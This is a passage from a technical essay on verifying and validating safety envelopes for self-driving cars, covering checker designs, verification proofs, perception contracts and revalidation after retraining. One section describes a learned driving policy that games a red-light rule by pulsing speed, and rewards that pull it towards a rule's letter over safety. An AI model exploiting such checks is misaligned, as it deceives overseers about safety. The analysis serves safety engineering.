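A checker that can only switch between the doer and full braking is fairly easy to verify but makes the ride uncomfortable. If it returns control as soon as the vehicle re-enters the envelope, the doer may repeat its mistake, and the brakes will pulse on and off. Hobbs and colleagues describe "latched" designs that avoid this by keeping the fallback in control until a separate condition is met. For a car, that condition might be a gap 10 metres longer than the minimum.

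The checker can instead choose the permitted action closest to the one the doer commands. If the doer commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² and the envelope requires braking at 1 m/s² or more, the checker brakes at 1 m/s² rather than 6 m/s². The barrier function described earlier can supply such limits. Choosing the closest permitted action makes the ride smoother, but it requires more computing power and more complicated code, which somebody has to verify.

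Corrections can also produce a manoeuvre that nobody planned. If the doer is accelerating into a gap in the next lane and the checker reduces only the acceleration, the car may end up between the lanes. The checker therefore has to test the whole corrected trajectory, including whether the fallback would still work from every point on it.

### A fallback that still drives

Koopman's slides refer to the time before safety software for autonomous machines as "the Big Red Button era". Pressing a button that cuts the power is often enough to make a factory robot safe, but not a car on a motorway. From 30 m/s, a car takes 5 seconds and 75 metres to stop at 6 m/s², or 15 seconds and 225 metres at 2 m/s², and it may have to steer round a bend while stopping. The fallback therefore needs brakes, steering, power and some knowledge of the road, all of which must survive whatever disabled the doer.

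A car can stop, but Hobbs and colleagues point out that a fixed-wing aircraft needs a safe circle to fly and a spacecraft needs a safe orbit. Their mathematics treats a stationary vehicle as safe because it will stay where it is. In traffic, however, another vehicle may hit it, or it may have stopped on a level crossing. A fallback for a motorway vehicle might first try to reach the hard shoulder, or failing that continue slowly to an exit, and stop in its lane only if neither is possible.

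Each added option needs its own checks. The FAA VAIL project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* describes a similar choice for aircraft that automatically avoid hitting the ground. A fighter can always roll level and climb, so it needs only one manoeuvre. Slower aircraft climb poorly but turn quickly, so they need at least three. With several, a common approach is to wait until only one would still work and then use it. This avoids many unnecessary interventions but leaves no alternative if that manoeuvre fails.

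### When the fallback does the harm

A Cruise robotaxi injured a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 during a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk. In this crash, described earlier, the robotaxi hit her, stopped and then pulled over. Cruise commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, for which the engineering firm Exponent analysed the vehicle's data. They found that the software had wrongly identified the collision as a side impact, so the robotaxi moved towards the edge of the road instead of staying where it was, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour. The following month Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to correct the software.

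Pulling over is often sensible after a minor collision, because a car that stays in its lane may be hit again. An envelope based on distances to other road users would probably have allowed the robotaxi to pull over here too, because it had lost track of the pedestrian. She would not have been on a list of road users produced by the same perception system, and the road ahead may well have looked clear.

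The checker therefore has to test the fallback's actions as well as the doer's, and some of those tests depend on what has just happened. Hobbs and colleagues discuss interlocks, such as the one that stops a lift from moving while its doors are open. A similar interlock could keep a robotaxi still after a collision until the vehicle has accounted for whatever it hit or a person has checked underneath. Applying this rule to every bump would leave more robotaxis blocking the road, which was already a problem for San Francisco's fire crews. That still seems better than moving a vehicle that may have somebody under it.

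### Needless interventions

Because real dangers are rare, a checker that catches all of them may still be wrong most of the times it intervenes. Suppose a vehicle needs the checker once every 100,000 miles, and the checker also intervenes needlessly once every 1,000 miles. Over 100,000 miles, it intervenes 101 times, and 100 of those, or 99%, are needless.

For the fleet of 1,000 robotaxis from earlier examples, which drives 200,000 miles a day, this means two useful interventions and 200 needless ones every day. If one needless stop in 1,000 led to a rear-end collision, the checker would cause a collision every five days.

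Developers might then loosen the envelope. Suppose this cuts needless interventions by 90% but causes the checker to miss one real danger in ten. The fleet now has 20 needless stops a day and a rear-end collision every 50 days, but also a missed danger every five days. About 92% of the remaining interventions are still needless, so developers have a reason to loosen the envelope again.

The evidence developers see also favours loosening the checker. Needless stops appear in the logs every day and passengers complain about them, while a missed danger may not show up for weeks. When the checker does prevent a crash, the logs show only that the car braked and hit nothing, which can look much like a needless stop.

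Engineers also handled this problem in the automatic ground avoidance system on some American fighter aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who lost consciousness over Arizona in 2016 and fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before the system pulled the aircraft out of the dive. The system's designers still ranked avoiding collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot thought a single false activation would probably make pilots switch the system off.

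In 1995, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they were no longer comfortable, to find out when an intervention would feel needless. Based on the results, the designers let the system act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained. The FAA VAIL project reports that F-16s with the system had gone more than eight years without an accident of this kind.

This is a good record, but the ranking suits an aircraft with a pilot better than a driverless car. When the aircraft's system cannot tell whether to act and does nothing, a trained person is usually still flying, whereas a car whose checker does nothing is left to a doer that nobody has verified. Similarly, Koopman (2017) notes in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that a vehicle needs human supervision in situations that the envelope classes as neither safe nor unsafe. A vehicle without a supervisor therefore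 has to treat those situations as unsafe.

Koopman expects developers to widen the safe region over time, but warns that envelopes that permit more driving are likely to be more complex. For example, separate envelopes for different road conditions would prevent many needless stops without allowing more risk, but would give engineers more rules to verify. Lowering a threshold is tempting, perhaps because it adds no code.

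### Repairing trajectories to obey traffic law

*REDriver* is designed to make interventions milder by repairing trajectories before they break traffic law. It sits between Apollo's planner and controls, and scores each trajectory by how far it is from breaking a rule. Under a 90 km/h limit, a trajectory that reaches 85 km/h scores 5. A score of zero or less is a violation, and the software intervenes when the score falls below a chosen threshold.

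In the example trajectory, the light ahead is red by the eighth second, when the car would be 0.75 metres past the stop line. With a threshold of 10, the repair works like this:

- The software looks for the earliest point with too low a score. This is at six seconds, when the car is 8.15 metres from the line and the score is 6.15.
- It calculates how much a small change in each variable would change the score, and finds that the car's position matters most.
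- It moves that point back by 7.7 metres, which raises the score to 13.85.

The rest of the trajectory stays the same, so the last point is still past the line and the car depends on further repairs in later cycles. The repaired plan is also inconsistent, because the car would have to average 8.3 m/s to cover 16.6 metres in the last two seconds, but its planned speed during that time is at most 5.1 m/s. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore such connections between variables because they treat Apollo's planner as a black box.

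They tested the software in a simulator, on scenarios already known to make Apollo break Chinese traffic law. For each of three junctions, the table shows how many of 100 runs complied with the law on traffic lights.

| Junction | Apollo alone | With *REDriver*, best threshold | With *REDriver*, threshold of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 99 | 81 |
| Single-direction | 18 | 96 | 24 |
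| T-junction | 45 | 55 | 39 |

The large improvement at the first two junctions is not mainly an improvement in safety. Apollo failed there because it was too cautious and sometimes stopped at a green light when it had room to cross. *REDriver* made it drive on, which helps traffic, but a component that can make a car enter a junction needs at least as much scrutiny as one that can only brake. At the busy T-junction, Apollo's own emergency stop commands took priority over the repairs, which limited the benefit.

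A higher threshold makes the software more cautious, but too high a threshold does harm. The software altered between 4% and 8% of planned trajectories at the best thresholds, but between 17% and 52% at a threshold of 1.2, because many valid trajectories score only 1. At two of the junctions, fewer than half the runs obeyed the law when the threshold was 1.2.

The researchers found the range of possible scores by running Apollo in each scenario, so the threshold depends on the doer even though the wording of the rules doesn't. A retrained doer might need a different threshold. The repairs take under 2.5 milliseconds on average and under 12 at most, which is fast enough for driving. However, they don't guarantee that the car will obey the law, and the method assumes accurate sensor data.

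### Stopping when perception looks doubtful

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors the car's perception instead of assuming it is correct. The test car, a Volkswagen ID.3, has two learned detectors, one for camera images and one for lidar. A function monitor compares the objects they report within a zone around the car. The size of this zone depends on the car's speed, steering and braking distance. If the detectors disagree too much about an object in the zone, the car makes an emergency stop.

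In a car park, the researchers put a box with a picture of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera detector identified the picture as a truck, while the lidar detector did not identify a vehicle. The car stopped when the box entered the zone. The full design excludes a faulty detector by majority vote, but two detectors that disagree have no majority, so the monitor could detect that one was wrong but not which one.

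In a second test, a person lay on the ground in front of the car. An anomaly monitor, which detects camera images unlike the training data, raised an alarm and stopped the car. The researchers then retrained the perception model on the recording and repeated the test. This time the model recognised the person, so the monitor did not raise an alarm or trigger an emergency stop.

Aslam and colleagues present this as evidence that the system improves with experience, and recognising people who lie in the road is an improvement. But after retraining, the same person in the same place no longer triggered a safety response, and the car relied on its ordinary planning to stop. A rule against driving into solid objects would have applied in both tests.

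The design includes a fallback perception system that does not use machine learning. It groups lidar points and matches the groups to simple shapes, such as cylinders for pedestrians. A person lying down may not fit such a shape very well. The researchers have not yet tested the switch to this system. They describe their evaluation as qualitative and report no rates of missed dangers or false alarms. When the car cannot resolve a problem, a remote operator takes responsibility and must confirm that the problem is over before the car takes control again.

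### Training the doer to stay inside the envelope

Developers can also reduce interventions by training the doer to stay within the envelope. The doer that followed at 45 metres in the earlier example could learn to keep further back. Training can prevent many of the interventions caused by the doer's own driving, but not those caused by false detections.

Hobbs and colleagues describe two general methods for learners that improve by trial and error. Developers can change what the learner is rewarded for, or run the checker during training as a "shield" that blocks unsafe actions.

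Under the first method, the reward for leaving the envelope can outweigh the penalty. If merging into a gap that is too short earns two points for saving time and loses one point for the violation, the doer will learn to do it. Developers can raise the penalty or set a strict limit on violations, but the doer learns to respect that limit only in the situations it meets in training. Under the second method, the doer never experiences the results of its worst actions, so it may learn to rely on the shield unless it also loses points whenever the shield intervenes.

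Neither method weakens the checker's formal guarantee, which applies to any doer. But the guarantee covers only what the envelope restricts, and training can change the rest of the doer's behavior. Suppose the envelope allows 25 km/h past a parked bus. A doer that has learned from people might slow to 15 km/h when children are playing nearby, even though no rule requires it. A doer rewarded for speed and penalized only for breaking the envelope would earn more reward by driving at 25 km/h.

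The doer may also learn to exploit the wording of a rule. Sun and colleagues give a formula for the rule against passing a red light. If a car is within 2 metres of the stop line or junction and isn't turning right, its speed must drop below 0.5 m/s at some moment in the next three seconds. A car could satisfy this formula and still cross on red by accelerating at 2 m/s² for 1.5 seconds, braking equally hard for another 1.5, and repeating. It would move 4.5 metres each time and cross a 15-metre junction in about ten seconds.

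No human driver would do this, and a doer trained on human driving would have little reason to, but rewarding a doer for making progress without breaking the formula would encourage it. The doer would then have a perfect record of compliance with the red-light rule, and an assessor who looked only at the number of interventions would think that the training had worked.

Training the doer on the envelope therefore seems reasonable as long as developers don't also use the envelope to judge the result. They could instead compare how the doer behaves in situations that no rule covers, such as the children near the bus, before and after training. They could also leave some safety rules out of training and count how often the doer breaks them.

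### What companies say they use

Several companies that rely on learned driving say they also have a separate safety layer. Waymo wrote in December 2025 that an onboard validation layer checks the trajectories from its learned model. Nvidia said in January 2026 that its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs a conventional safety system in parallel with a learned driver that handles the whole driving task. A human has to supervise the CLA, so its safety record won't show how well the safety system would work without supervision. In 2024, Mobileye described a design in which a "guardian" checks the main system's plan and a fallback takes over if the guardian rejects it.

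These descriptions, which come from the companies themselves, suggest that the doer/checker pattern remains common even as learned models take over more of the driving, but they don't show how independent the layers are. An assessor would need to know whether each layer uses the same perception as the learned driver, what its fallback does after a collision, how many times it intervenes per thousand miles, and how often the company has loosened its thresholds.

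## Proving that the vehicle keeps to the envelope, and testing whether the envelope is right

A vehicle can obey its safety envelope and still crash. Suppose it keeps the 79.1 metres that the car-following example requires, and the car ahead hits a boulder and stops instantly. The vehicle would pass verification because it did what the definition required, but validation should find a fault in the definition, which allowed the crash.

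The two questions also need different evidence. Verification compares the vehicle with a written definition, so it can use mathematics. *D4+* (2025) describes verification as a formal guarantee that a system has the required properties for every possible input and starting state. But no proof can show that the required properties are the right ones, so validation needs evidence from real roads. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) draws the same distinction for software monitors. Engineers validate a monitor by showing that it enforces the properties they intended, and verify it by showing that the compiled code does what the monitor's definition requires.

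In a doer/checker design, verification must cover the rule, the switch to the fallback, the checker's code and the information the checker receives. The available guarantees become weaker as they cover more of the real vehicle.

### Machine-checked proofs

People can check the inductive proof for car-following by hand, but they sometimes overlook things. The published lemma, for example, left out the condition that b must be smaller than B. In a machine-checked proof, software accepts a step only if it follows from fixed logical rules. The model Strauss and Mitsch wrote for their theorem prover explicitly includes the missing condition.

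They also proved that the RSS distance is the shortest that prevents a collision in the worst case. Anyone who thinks the distance is too long therefore has to dispute one of the assumptions.

Strauss and Mitsch also proved both results for two cars driving towards each other on a narrow road, where both have to brake. If each car is travelling at 10 m/s and has the follower's values from the earlier example (0.5 seconds, 2 m/s² and 4 m/s²), they must start braking when they are about 41 metres apart. The proofs assume very simple equations of motion, without tyre friction, and don't cover sideways movement, which is harder because a car can start drifting the other way without first stopping to change gear.

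A prover checks only the model it is given, and that model can be wrong. In the published description of this model, a formula for the front car seems to lack a minus sign. According to the text, the front car may brake at up to B when the gap is too short, but the formula makes it accelerate at B or more. If the prover's file contains the same error, the proof could be valid and still not cover a front car that brakes when the gap is too short. This is probably a misprint, but an assessor would have to read the file to be sure.

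Each driving situation needs its own rule and proof, and producing them by hand takes a long time. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* automates much of this work for a car turning across the path of an oncoming one. The researchers assume that the turning car responds to danger by stopping as quickly as it can. Their software works backwards from the possible collisions to find a starting condition that rules them all out. The search took a couple of minutes, with some hints from the researchers.

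The condition was tested in simulation with 2,916 combinations of starting positions and speeds. Each combination was run with eight behaviours by the oncoming car, from braking at 5 m/s² to accelerating at 2 m/s².

| | Condition met | Condition not met |
|---|---|---|
| Collision in at least one run | 0 | 558 |
| No collision in any run | 2,296 | 62 |

The condition missed no collisions, and only 62 of its warnings (10%) were false alarms. Some of those cases might have ended in a collision if the oncoming car had changed its acceleration partway through, which the simulation didn't try. The simulated cars seem to follow the same simple equations as the cars in the proof, so the test supports the derivation but doesn't show that real cars behave this way. The condition also covers only two cars that keep to their lanes, and only one response, although a car already in the middle of the junction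 may do better to drive on.

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* proves that a vehicle can safely switch to its fallback, which a proof of the rule alone doesn't show. It covers the doer and checker design and a version with two fallbacks. The first fallback takes the vehicle to a chosen stopping place on the hard shoulder, but is guaranteed to get there only if the surrounding cars keep a constant speed. If one of them brakes, the second fallback just keeps the RSS distance, so the vehicle avoids a collision but might not reach the shoulder. The proof assumes that nobody hits the vehicle from behind. The researchers also limited the number of switches, or the time allowed for them, so that the vehicle couldn't switch back and forth forever without finishing its manoeuvre.

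Hasuo asks for a further proof that the response follows the five common-sense rules of RSS, so that other drivers can rely on the vehicle. He can argue this only informally, because the rules are written in ordinary language. Software can't determine whether a formula captures what people mean by cutting in "recklessly", so a person has to judge that, which makes it a question of validation.

### Checking the checker's code

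Strauss and Mitsch also translate a version of their controller into Python and prove that the program can only reach states that the model allows. The proof assumes that the program computes with exact real numbers. Ordinary rounding errors hardly matter for a distance of 79.1 metres, but some special floating-point values do matter.

Koopman's slides list faults that engineers found by feeding abnormal inputs to robots' software. One is poor handling of NaN ("not a number"), which a computer produces when a calculation has no valid result. Any test of whether NaN is smaller or larger than a number comes out false. Suppose a checker is coded to brake if the gap is less than the safe distance. If a faulty sensor makes the gap NaN, the checker won't brake. A checker coded to brake unless the gap is at least the safe distance would brake, even though the two rules are equivalent for ordinary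 numbers.

The slides also mention clocks that run backwards and programs that accept out-of-date data. If a vehicle is closing on another at 10 m/s, a measurement that is half a second old overstates the gap by 5 metres. A proof about the rule would not reveal any of these faults.

Jackson and colleagues worked on the code itself, annotating their 32-line checker with conditions that must hold at each point, so that the proof follows almost directly from the annotations. They proved separately that every loop ends, so the checker can't run forever. The code is in Python, and they left out the proof that its inputs have the right types. They would expect a real vehicle to use a language better suited to verification, such as a restricted form of C.

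A compiler can still introduce errors into correct code, so CopilotVerifier, the tool presented in the 2026 report on monitors, checks each compiled monitor against its definition. This avoids having to prove that the compiler works for every program.

### Guarantees that allow for perception errors

All these proofs assume that the checker has accurate positions and speeds. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign uses a weaker assumption. According to Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, the group starts from a vehicle that would be safe with perfect perception and determines how much perception error it can tolerate. The result is a "perception contract", a range within which the perception system's output must fall. The magazine compares this to driving with a speedometer that is never off by more than 5 miles per hour. The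 driver can still obey the speed limit by keeping the reading that far below it.

With a contract of this kind, engineers only have to compare the network's output with the true position, so nobody has to define a lane or a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, applied the idea to a simulated electric car that steers by camera. The car starts within 1.2 metres of the centre of its lane, and must never be more than 2 metres from it. They divided the car's possible positions and headings into as many as 160 cells, and treated each cell as follows:

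- They collected at least 300 simulated images and used them to find the typical error of the lane-detection network.
- They calculated the largest range of estimates around that typical value for which the car's next steering command would not make its tracking error worse.
- They used an automatic program checker to verify the steering code for every estimate in that range.
- They measured how often the network's actual estimates fell inside the range.

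Only the last step depends on the network's accuracy, and its results varied widely. In several of the smallest cells, more than 90% of the estimates were in the range. Near the centre of the lane, almost none were, because a perfectly centred car's position can only get worse, so even a tiny perception error breaks the requirement. Hsieh and colleagues consider this harmless, since the car is exactly where it should be. That is reasonable, but the proof still doesn't cover the region where a well-driven car spends most of its time, and covering that region would require a different condition.

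Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use the contract while the car is driving. They use it to find all the true situations that could have produced the network's estimate, and the car then acts as though the riskiest of these were real. For example, if the network estimates that the vehicle ahead is 40 metres away, and the contract allows a true distance of 30 to 45 metres, the car behaves as if the distance were 30. They prove that the car stays safe as long as the true situation is always among those the contract allows.

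They tested this on lane keeping and cruise control in a driving simulator, using the RSS formula for emergency braking. The 54 scenarios combined three roads, three controllers and six kinds of weather, five of them chosen to be difficult. A scenario counted as unsafe if the car left its lane or hit the car ahead.

| Source of the car's information | Safe scenarios out of 54 |
|---|---|
| True positions from the simulator | 54 |
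| Learned perception | 9 |
| Learned perception, corrected by the contract | 42 |

The first two rows show how much safety can depend on perception. The same controllers were safe in every scenario when they had the true positions, but only in clear weather when they relied on the learned detectors. The correction prevented 33 of the 45 failures, and those 33 runs took only 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect perception.

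The other 12 failures occurred because the true situation fell outside the contract. The contract is a neural network trained on about 5,000 examples from the simulator, and it included the true situation in 91.2% of the test data. At ten estimates a second, it would be wrong almost once a second on average, though the errors presumably come in clusters. The guarantee therefore depends on the data used to train both the contract and the detector.

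Choosing the riskiest situation also works better for braking than for steering. If a car brakes hard enough for a gap of 30 metres, it has also braked hard enough for one of 45. But if the car might be too far left or too far right, the two cases need opposite corrections, and neither correction is safe in both.

### Statistical guarantees

If a contract can fail, engineers can try to put an upper bound on how often it does. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) does this for an emergency-braking system with a learned obstacle detector. When the car detects an obstacle, it chooses between no braking, light braking and full braking; otherwise, it doesn't brake. The researchers estimate the probability of detection, adjust the estimate to be cautious, and use it to analyse the collision risk. They have to assume that a fairly simple statistical model can describe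 the true detection probabilities.

Any such analysis also needs an assumption about how errors in successive images are related. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 20% of images, and the car has ten chances to detect someone before it is too late to stop. If the misses are independent, all ten chances fail about once in 10 million approaches. If the detector instead misses the same one person in five in every image, its overall miss rate is still 20%, but the car fails to stop for one person in five. If the people it misses are wheelchair users, the original problem with the training data remains, and an average over all images would conceal it.

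The guarantee also applies only to conditions like those in the sample. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds a model of perception from sample drives, derives a safety guarantee, and then separately tests whether the guarantee holds in the setting where the vehicle will operate. This test is necessary because nobody knows the true distribution of lighting, weather and other conditions that affect a camera.

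Even if a perfect sample of 10,000 independent images contains no violations of the contract, testers can be 95% confident only that the violation rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At ten images a second, that allows about 11 violations an hour. To show directly that there is less than one violation in a billion hours, they would need about 100 trillion images with no violations. A single violation often does no harm, so this target is stricter than necessary, but testers who relax it must again consider how errors cluster.

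### Searching for violations in simulation

The weakest kind of verification is to search for a counterexample. Engineers give each simulated drive a score, such as the actual gap minus the safe distance, and an optimiser varies the other cars' movements to make the score as low as possible. A score below zero is a violation. *D4+* uses optimisation this way to find hostile driving manoeuvres.

Such a search can use the complete vehicle software, including parts that nobody can analyse, and it often finds faults quickly. Miao and colleagues chose five kinds of difficult weather through extensive manual testing, and the learned perception system failed in all 45 scenarios that used them. They found the manual search slow and would like to use the contract to help find dangerous conditions.

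A search that finds no crashes is hard to interpret. In the intersection study, the number of behaviours that led to a collision varied greatly between the unsafe combinations. If only one behaviour in 10,000 causes a crash, testers who choose behaviours at random need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of finding it. An optimiser may need far fewer runs or may never find it. Because an optimiser doesn't sample at random, testers can't estimate a crash rate from its failure to find a crash. A proof avoids this problem by covering the extremes of what the other car can do, however rare they are.

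### The same scheme for AI in general

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) generalises this approach to other AI systems. It proposes three components: a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm. In RSS, the world model is the equations of motion with the assumptions about other drivers, the specification is that the vehicle causes no collision, and the verifier is the theorem prover. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) sets out the main objection, that a proof applies to the model and not to the physical world, which is too complicated to model and measure accurately enough. Autonomous vehicles give some support to both sides, because researchers have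 proved useful results about braking distances but had to assume how hard a stranger's car can brake. Dickson's objection is stronger for harms that have no equations comparable to those for a braking car.

### Do vehicles that keep to the envelope crash less?

To validate an envelope, researchers can replay recorded crashes and near misses and check whether the vehicles had left the envelope beforehand. A crash counts as a missed case if the vehicle stayed inside the envelope until it was too late to avoid the collision. A false alarm is a departure from the envelope that no crash or near miss followed. Studies need to report both, because an envelope that forbade all movement would have no missed cases but many false alarms.

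The RSS proof for car-following implies that if the follower responded properly and still hit the car ahead, at least one of the proof's assumptions must have been false. The front car may have braked harder than B, for example, or another car may have cut in. Collecting these missed cases shows which assumptions fail in practice and how often.

The data are better for near misses than for fatal crashes. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) compares several American sources. One covers about 32,000 fatal crashes a year, but it consists of police reports and similar records, which rarely give the positions and speeds needed to replay them. Another, SHRP 2, recorded 34.5 million miles of everyday driving, including about 7,000 near-crashes with continuous measurements.

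To find these near-crashes, an algorithm first looked for signs such as hard braking and swerving, and people then checked the video. This method favours cases in which somebody reacted. If a driver passed within centimetres of a cyclist without noticing, the algorithm may have missed it.

Hassanin and colleagues' test of RSS on near-crashes from Shanghai, described earlier, is a partial example of such a replay. The reduction in severity was encouraging, but the test covered only car-following, and only events in which the human driver had avoided a collision. It also doesn't show how often the same controllers would brake needlessly in ordinary traffic.

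Testing the envelope requires comparing near-crashes with ordinary driving. SHRP 2 has one near-crash for about every 4,900 miles. Esterle and colleagues found German drivers too close to the car ahead about 8% of the time. If the drivers in SHRP 2 were too close for 8% of their distance, they would drive about 390 miles outside the envelope for every near-crash, so almost all departures would be false alarms even if the envelope were a very good guide to danger.

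A better measure is how much the risk rises outside the envelope. Suppose following vehicles are too close 8% of the time, but were too close just before 60% of rear-end near-crashes. The rate of near-crashes is then about 17 times as high outside the envelope as inside it, since (0.60/0.08) divided by (0.40/0.92) is 17. The other 40% of near-crashes happened at distances the rule allows, so in this hypothetical example the distance rule is useful but not enough.

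Even a ratio of 17 wouldn't prove that enforcing the distance prevents crashes. Drivers who follow too closely may also speed or look at their phones, and a longer gap wouldn't change those habits. To separate the causes, researchers could compare the same drivers at different following distances, or simulate each near-crash with only the gap changed.

Researchers replaying a human driver's crash also have to decide whether to use values for human drivers or for the autonomous vehicle. At 30 m/s, the safe distance is 79.1 metres with the autonomous vehicle's response time, and nearly twice that with the response time fitted to drivers in Los Angeles. If a human driver crashed after following at 100 metres, the autonomous vehicle's envelope would class that gap as safe. This may be right, because the vehicle would have started braking 1.4 seconds sooner than the human. A replay should therefore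 test the human driver against human values, and then simulate what the autonomous vehicle would have done in the same position.

Developers can eventually use fleet crash rates to test the whole vehicle, but those rates don't separate the envelope's contribution from the doer's. To separate them, developers could record each time the checker intervenes and simulate what would have happened without the intervention.

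### Surprises that nobody has seen

Replays cover only events that have already happened. Koopman uses a simple calculation to show why that matters. Suppose a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles. They will meet about 1,000 surprises in either of these cases:

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
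| Miles between surprises of any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds seen during testing | All, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after fixing every kind seen | Very many | 1.01 million |

In the first case, the developers can hope to fix every problem. In the second, after a billion miles they have fixed about 1,000 kinds of problem, and 99,000 remain. Each remaining kind still occurs once every 100 billion miles, so the vehicle has a problem once every 1.01 million miles, only 1% less often than before the repairs.

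Koopman suspects that real roads are more like the second case, though he puts a question mark after the claim. Developers can get some idea of which case applies from their own records. In the first case, by the end of testing, almost every new surprise will be of a kind already seen. In the second, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises will be of a kind seen only once. The proportion of surprises whose kind was seen only once is a standard estimate of the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind, which here is about 99%.

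The people who write an envelope haven't seen those 99,000 kinds of surprise either. If they write a rule for each problem they know about, their envelope will be as incomplete as the training data. Quanta Magazine quotes Dragos Margineantu of Boeing on a related danger: "Most errors happen when we do things that we think we know".

However, a rule can cover a surprise that nobody foresaw. The crude rule against driving into solid objects applies to articulated buses, wheelchair users and fallen pianos. If a set of such rules prevented harm in 90% of surprises, whether familiar or not, harmful surprises would occur once every 10 million miles, a far greater improvement than the 1% from fixing them individually. The remaining 10% would include events that break an assumption, such as the boulder, and harms that no rule covers, such as driving into wet concrete.

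Testing can also measure this kind of coverage quite well. The 1,000 surprises in Koopman's second case don't include everything that can go wrong, but they are a good sample of it. If the checker handles 900 of them, its true coverage is probably between 88% and 92%. This estimate also applies to unseen kinds of surprise, as long as the rules affect them in similar ways. Developers must finalize the envelope before they collect the sample. If they add a rule after each surprise and then count again, they will get 100% coverage of the surprises they have already seen, which doesn't measure how well the checker will handle new ones.

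This argument supports using a few broad rules rather than many specific ones. It also shows why validation has to go beyond the events the rule writers had in mind, which their rules are most likely to handle.

### Tracing the definition back to its sources

Verification and validation can both give misleading results if the tests share a gap with the training data. An assessor can look for such links by tracing everything the envelope depends on back to its origin:

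1. List every live input, fixed parameter and ODD condition that the checker uses. Add every scenario and every label that the testers use to judge it.
2. For each item, find out who or what produced it, and then what that source relied on. Continue until the trail reaches a physical measurement, a law, a person's recorded decision or a dataset.
3. Compare the result with the same history for the doer's training set. Look for shared recordings, and also for shared locations, sensors, simulators, labelling software and annotators.
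4. Where the documents show no link, test for one. For example, delete a pedestrian from the doer's list of objects and see whether the checker still reacts.
5. For each link, decide what would happen if the training data were wrong, and then remove the link, add a margin or record why it is acceptable.

The second step matters most, because the immediate source often looks independent. This invented audit of a robotaxi shows how a link can appear further back:

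| Item | Immediate source | What lies behind it | Link to the training set | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap to the car ahead | Checker's own radar | Factory calibration against a measured target | None found | None needed |
| Pedestrian's position | List of road users | The doer's camera network | Direct | Give the checker its own lidar |
| Front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s² | Consultant's report | Recordings supplied by the developer, also used for training | Hidden | Use a limit from brake tests or regulations |
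| Road is dry | Road-surface classifier | Labels from the firm that labelled the training images | Hidden | Assume a wet road unless a separate sensor disagrees |
| Crossing scenarios | Simulator | Pedestrian figures that also generated training images | Shared gap | Add figures chosen by disability groups and crash investigators |
| Count of missed pedestrians | Human annotators | Boxes first drawn by the doer's detector, then corrected | Hidden | Label a sample from raw data, without the boxes |

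The last row is easy to overlook. Annotators who start from the detector's boxes will correct many mistakes, but they are less likely to notice a person who has no box. If the detector misses 100 people and the annotators find 60 of them, the test will show 60 misses and count the other 40 people as empty road.

Some links between data sources don't appear in any document. Two companies might collect their data separately, with different cameras, and both avoid driving in snow because their safety drivers dislike it. An assessor who compares only filenames and suppliers will miss this shared gap. It helps to ask what each source is missing as well as where it came from, and to include people outside the project, such as wheelchair users, road workers and firefighters, when asking what is missing. They can't list all 99,000 remaining surprises either, but they will know about some that the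 developers have never recorded.

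## Keeping the definition separate when the learned model is retrained

An audit like this describes one version of the vehicle, and developers may release another within weeks. Koopman and Wagner wrote in 2016 that any change to a training set would normally require complete revalidation, since nobody can predict how new data will alter what the model has learned. Complete revalidation is unworkable for a vehicle judged only by its crash record. To show that it is as safe as human drivers, the vehicle would have to cover 90 million miles without a fatal accident. The fleet of 1,000 robotaxis in the earlier examples drives 200,000 miles a day, so this would take about fifteen months. If developers retrained the model every month, they would have fifteen newer versions before they finished testing the first.

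The doer/checker design is meant to avoid this. The car-following proof applies to any doer, including one built after the proof. Evidence about the checker's code, sensors and parameter values also remains valid as long as none of these has changed.

Keeping the same checker doesn't make the new doer as safe as the old one. The remaining risk depends on how often the doer proposes something dangerous and how often the checker fails to block it. Suppose the old doer makes a dangerous proposal every 100,000 miles and the checker misses one in 1,000 of them. A dangerous action then gets through once every 100 million miles. If the new doer makes such a proposal every 10,000 miles, one gets through every 10 million miles with the same checker. The new doer may also make different mistakes, which the checker may be worse at catching.

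Testers can at least measure the rate of dangerous proposals much faster than the rate of deaths. At 200,000 miles a day, the fleet covers 3 million miles in 15 days. Over that distance, the old doer would make about 30 dangerous proposals and the new one about 300. Testers could detect a difference that large in simulation before the new doer carried any passengers.

### A worked change record

Developers can keep a change record that shows which evidence each kind of change invalidates. This one is for an invented robotaxi:

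| Change | Proofs of the rules and checker's code | Numbers in the envelope | Tests of the checker's information | Driving tests of the whole vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained planner | Keep | Keep | Keep | Repeat |
| Retrained perception, checker has its own lidar | Keep | Keep | Keep | Repeat |
| Retrained perception, checker shares it | Keep | Keep | Repeat | Repeat |
| New city | Keep | Review | Repeat where conditions differ | Repeat |
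| Changed traffic law | Redo for the changed rule | Review | Repeat if the rule covers something new | Repeat for the changed rule |

After a retrained planner, developers can keep the numbers only if nobody fitted them to the old planner, as happened with *REDriver*'s intervention threshold.

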